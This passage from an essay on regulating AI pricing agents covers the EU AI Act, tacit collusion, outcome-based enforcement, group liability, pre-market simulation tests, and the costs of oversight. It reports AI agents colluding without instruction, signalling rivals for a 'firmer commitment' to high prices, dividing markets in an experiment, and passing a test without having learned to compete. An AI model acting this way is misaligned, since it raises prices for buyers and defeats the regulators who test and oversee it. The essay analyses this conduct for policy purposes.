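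The European Union's AI Act doesn't treat agents as a separate category, but its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. The European Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act bans harmful manipulation and that transparency rules have applied since August 2026 to agents that deal with people. Further duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 or August 2028. These duties mostly concern the design and use of a single system, so they are poorly suited to prices that emerge when two systems interact. Competition law still applies, and Commission officials have confirmed several confidential investigations into algorithmic pricing, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

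### Why "agreement" is a poor test for agents

Two shops' agents can learn from public prices alone to stop undercutting each other, even if neither owner intended it. Customers may then pay as much as they would under a cartel, but a conspiracy is hard to prove because the owners never agreed to anything.

The law usually tolerates this kind of tacit coordination because a shop has to consider its rivals' prices, and a court could hardly order it to ignore them. This tolerance may do limited harm when people set prices, since they react slowly and misread one another, but it could cost buyers more if agents can watch every price and respond within seconds.

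Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, describes a more general version of the problem. Principals authorise each bargain their agents make, but not the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of bargains. A rule based on consent or intent can cover the individual bargains and still miss these prices and terms.

The agreement test works better when agents communicate. When an agent asks other sellers for a "firmer commitment" to high prices, its message is much like one from a human cartel member. In *AI and Consumer Markets*, Greenberg Traurig expects the UK's ban on cartels to be relevant when agents exchange price signals, even if no person told them to.

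### Judging the outcome instead

A rule based on outcomes would let a regulator act when prices stayed above the competitive level, whether or not anyone had agreed to raise them. It would cover tacit collusion, shared advisers and fixed random prices. Companies would also have a reason to check what their agents were doing, because they could be held responsible even if they hadn't known.

The main difficulty is that regulators rarely know the competitive price, since high prices can also reflect high costs, scarce stock or a better product. Even with a fairly accurate test, regulators would accuse many innocent firms if collusion were uncommon. Suppose agents collude in 50 of 1,000 local markets, and a test detects 80% of those cases but wrongly flags 10% of the other markets. It would flag 40 markets with collusion and 95 without, so about 70% of the accusations would be false. A shop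 also couldn't be sure in advance that it was obeying the law, because its prices would depend partly on its rivals.

Automatically penalising high prices would therefore be hard to justify. A regulator would have a stronger case for using high prices to decide where to investigate, and then changing the market instead of imposing a fine. The CMA's market investigations already come close to this. Depending on what it found, a regulator might limit access to rivals' live prices or require competing shops to use separate advisers.

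Tomašev and colleagues suggest holding a coordinated group of agents liable as a single entity, much as the law treats a corporation. This makes sense for a team with a common operator. If the agents belong to rival shops that never agreed to coordinate, someone would have to divide the damages among the shops, and a shop whose agent had done nothing unusual might have to pay for harm the others caused.

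A regulator could also assess agents before they enter a market. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) proposes that firms disclose pricing prompts and test them in simulations. In the paper's ten-round experiment, two agents told to be efficient divided a pair of products between them after two rounds, while agents told to dominate the market had only partly divided them after five. Reading the prompts would probably not have revealed this, so testing seems more useful than disclosure alone. A regulator would need to vary the tests, because Tran and Yu found that an agent can pass in one market without having learned to compete.

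### Objections to tighter control

Human review could be expensive. If a marketplace handled a million agent transactions a day and people spent five minutes reviewing each of 1% of them, it would need more than 100 full-time reviewers. Legal compliance adds to the cost. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the AI Act, data protection law, cybersecurity rules and product liability among the overlapping obligations for companies that provide agents. Large companies can spread these costs over many more sales than small shops can, so strict rules might reduce the number of competitors.

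A log that ties every action to a principal is also a detailed record of what people buy, ask about and can afford. Some forms of proof of personhood also scan a person's iris. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide much of this information, and Tomašev and colleagues want to use them to make an agent's separate dealings hard to link. But an agent's reputation depends on linking its past dealings, and a regulator looking for collusion needs a series of prices from the same seller. A workable system would need rules for who can link the records and when.

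Whoever runs the identity system would gain power over the market. Tomašev and colleagues mention that a law might prohibit dealing with unregistered agents. A business that lost its credential would then be shut out. Decentralised identifiers only partly solve this, because a credential is useful only if buyers trust its issuer, and many buyers would probably trust the largest marketplaces. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents strictly, while nobody has the authority to settle disputes between platforms. If a platform wrongly excluded a shop, the shop would need somewhere to appeal.

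Rules against coordination could also prevent cooperation that people want, such as agents combining several shops' deliveries into one van or warning one another about a fraudulent seller. If Chassang's norm enforcers refuse to trade with someone, a competition authority might even see that as an illegal boycott. The CMA notes that pricing algorithms can lower businesses' costs and help prices respond to changes in supply. A ban on reading rivals' prices would weaken the threat of punishment that sustains some collusion, but it could also keep a shop from noticing that a competitor had become cheaper.
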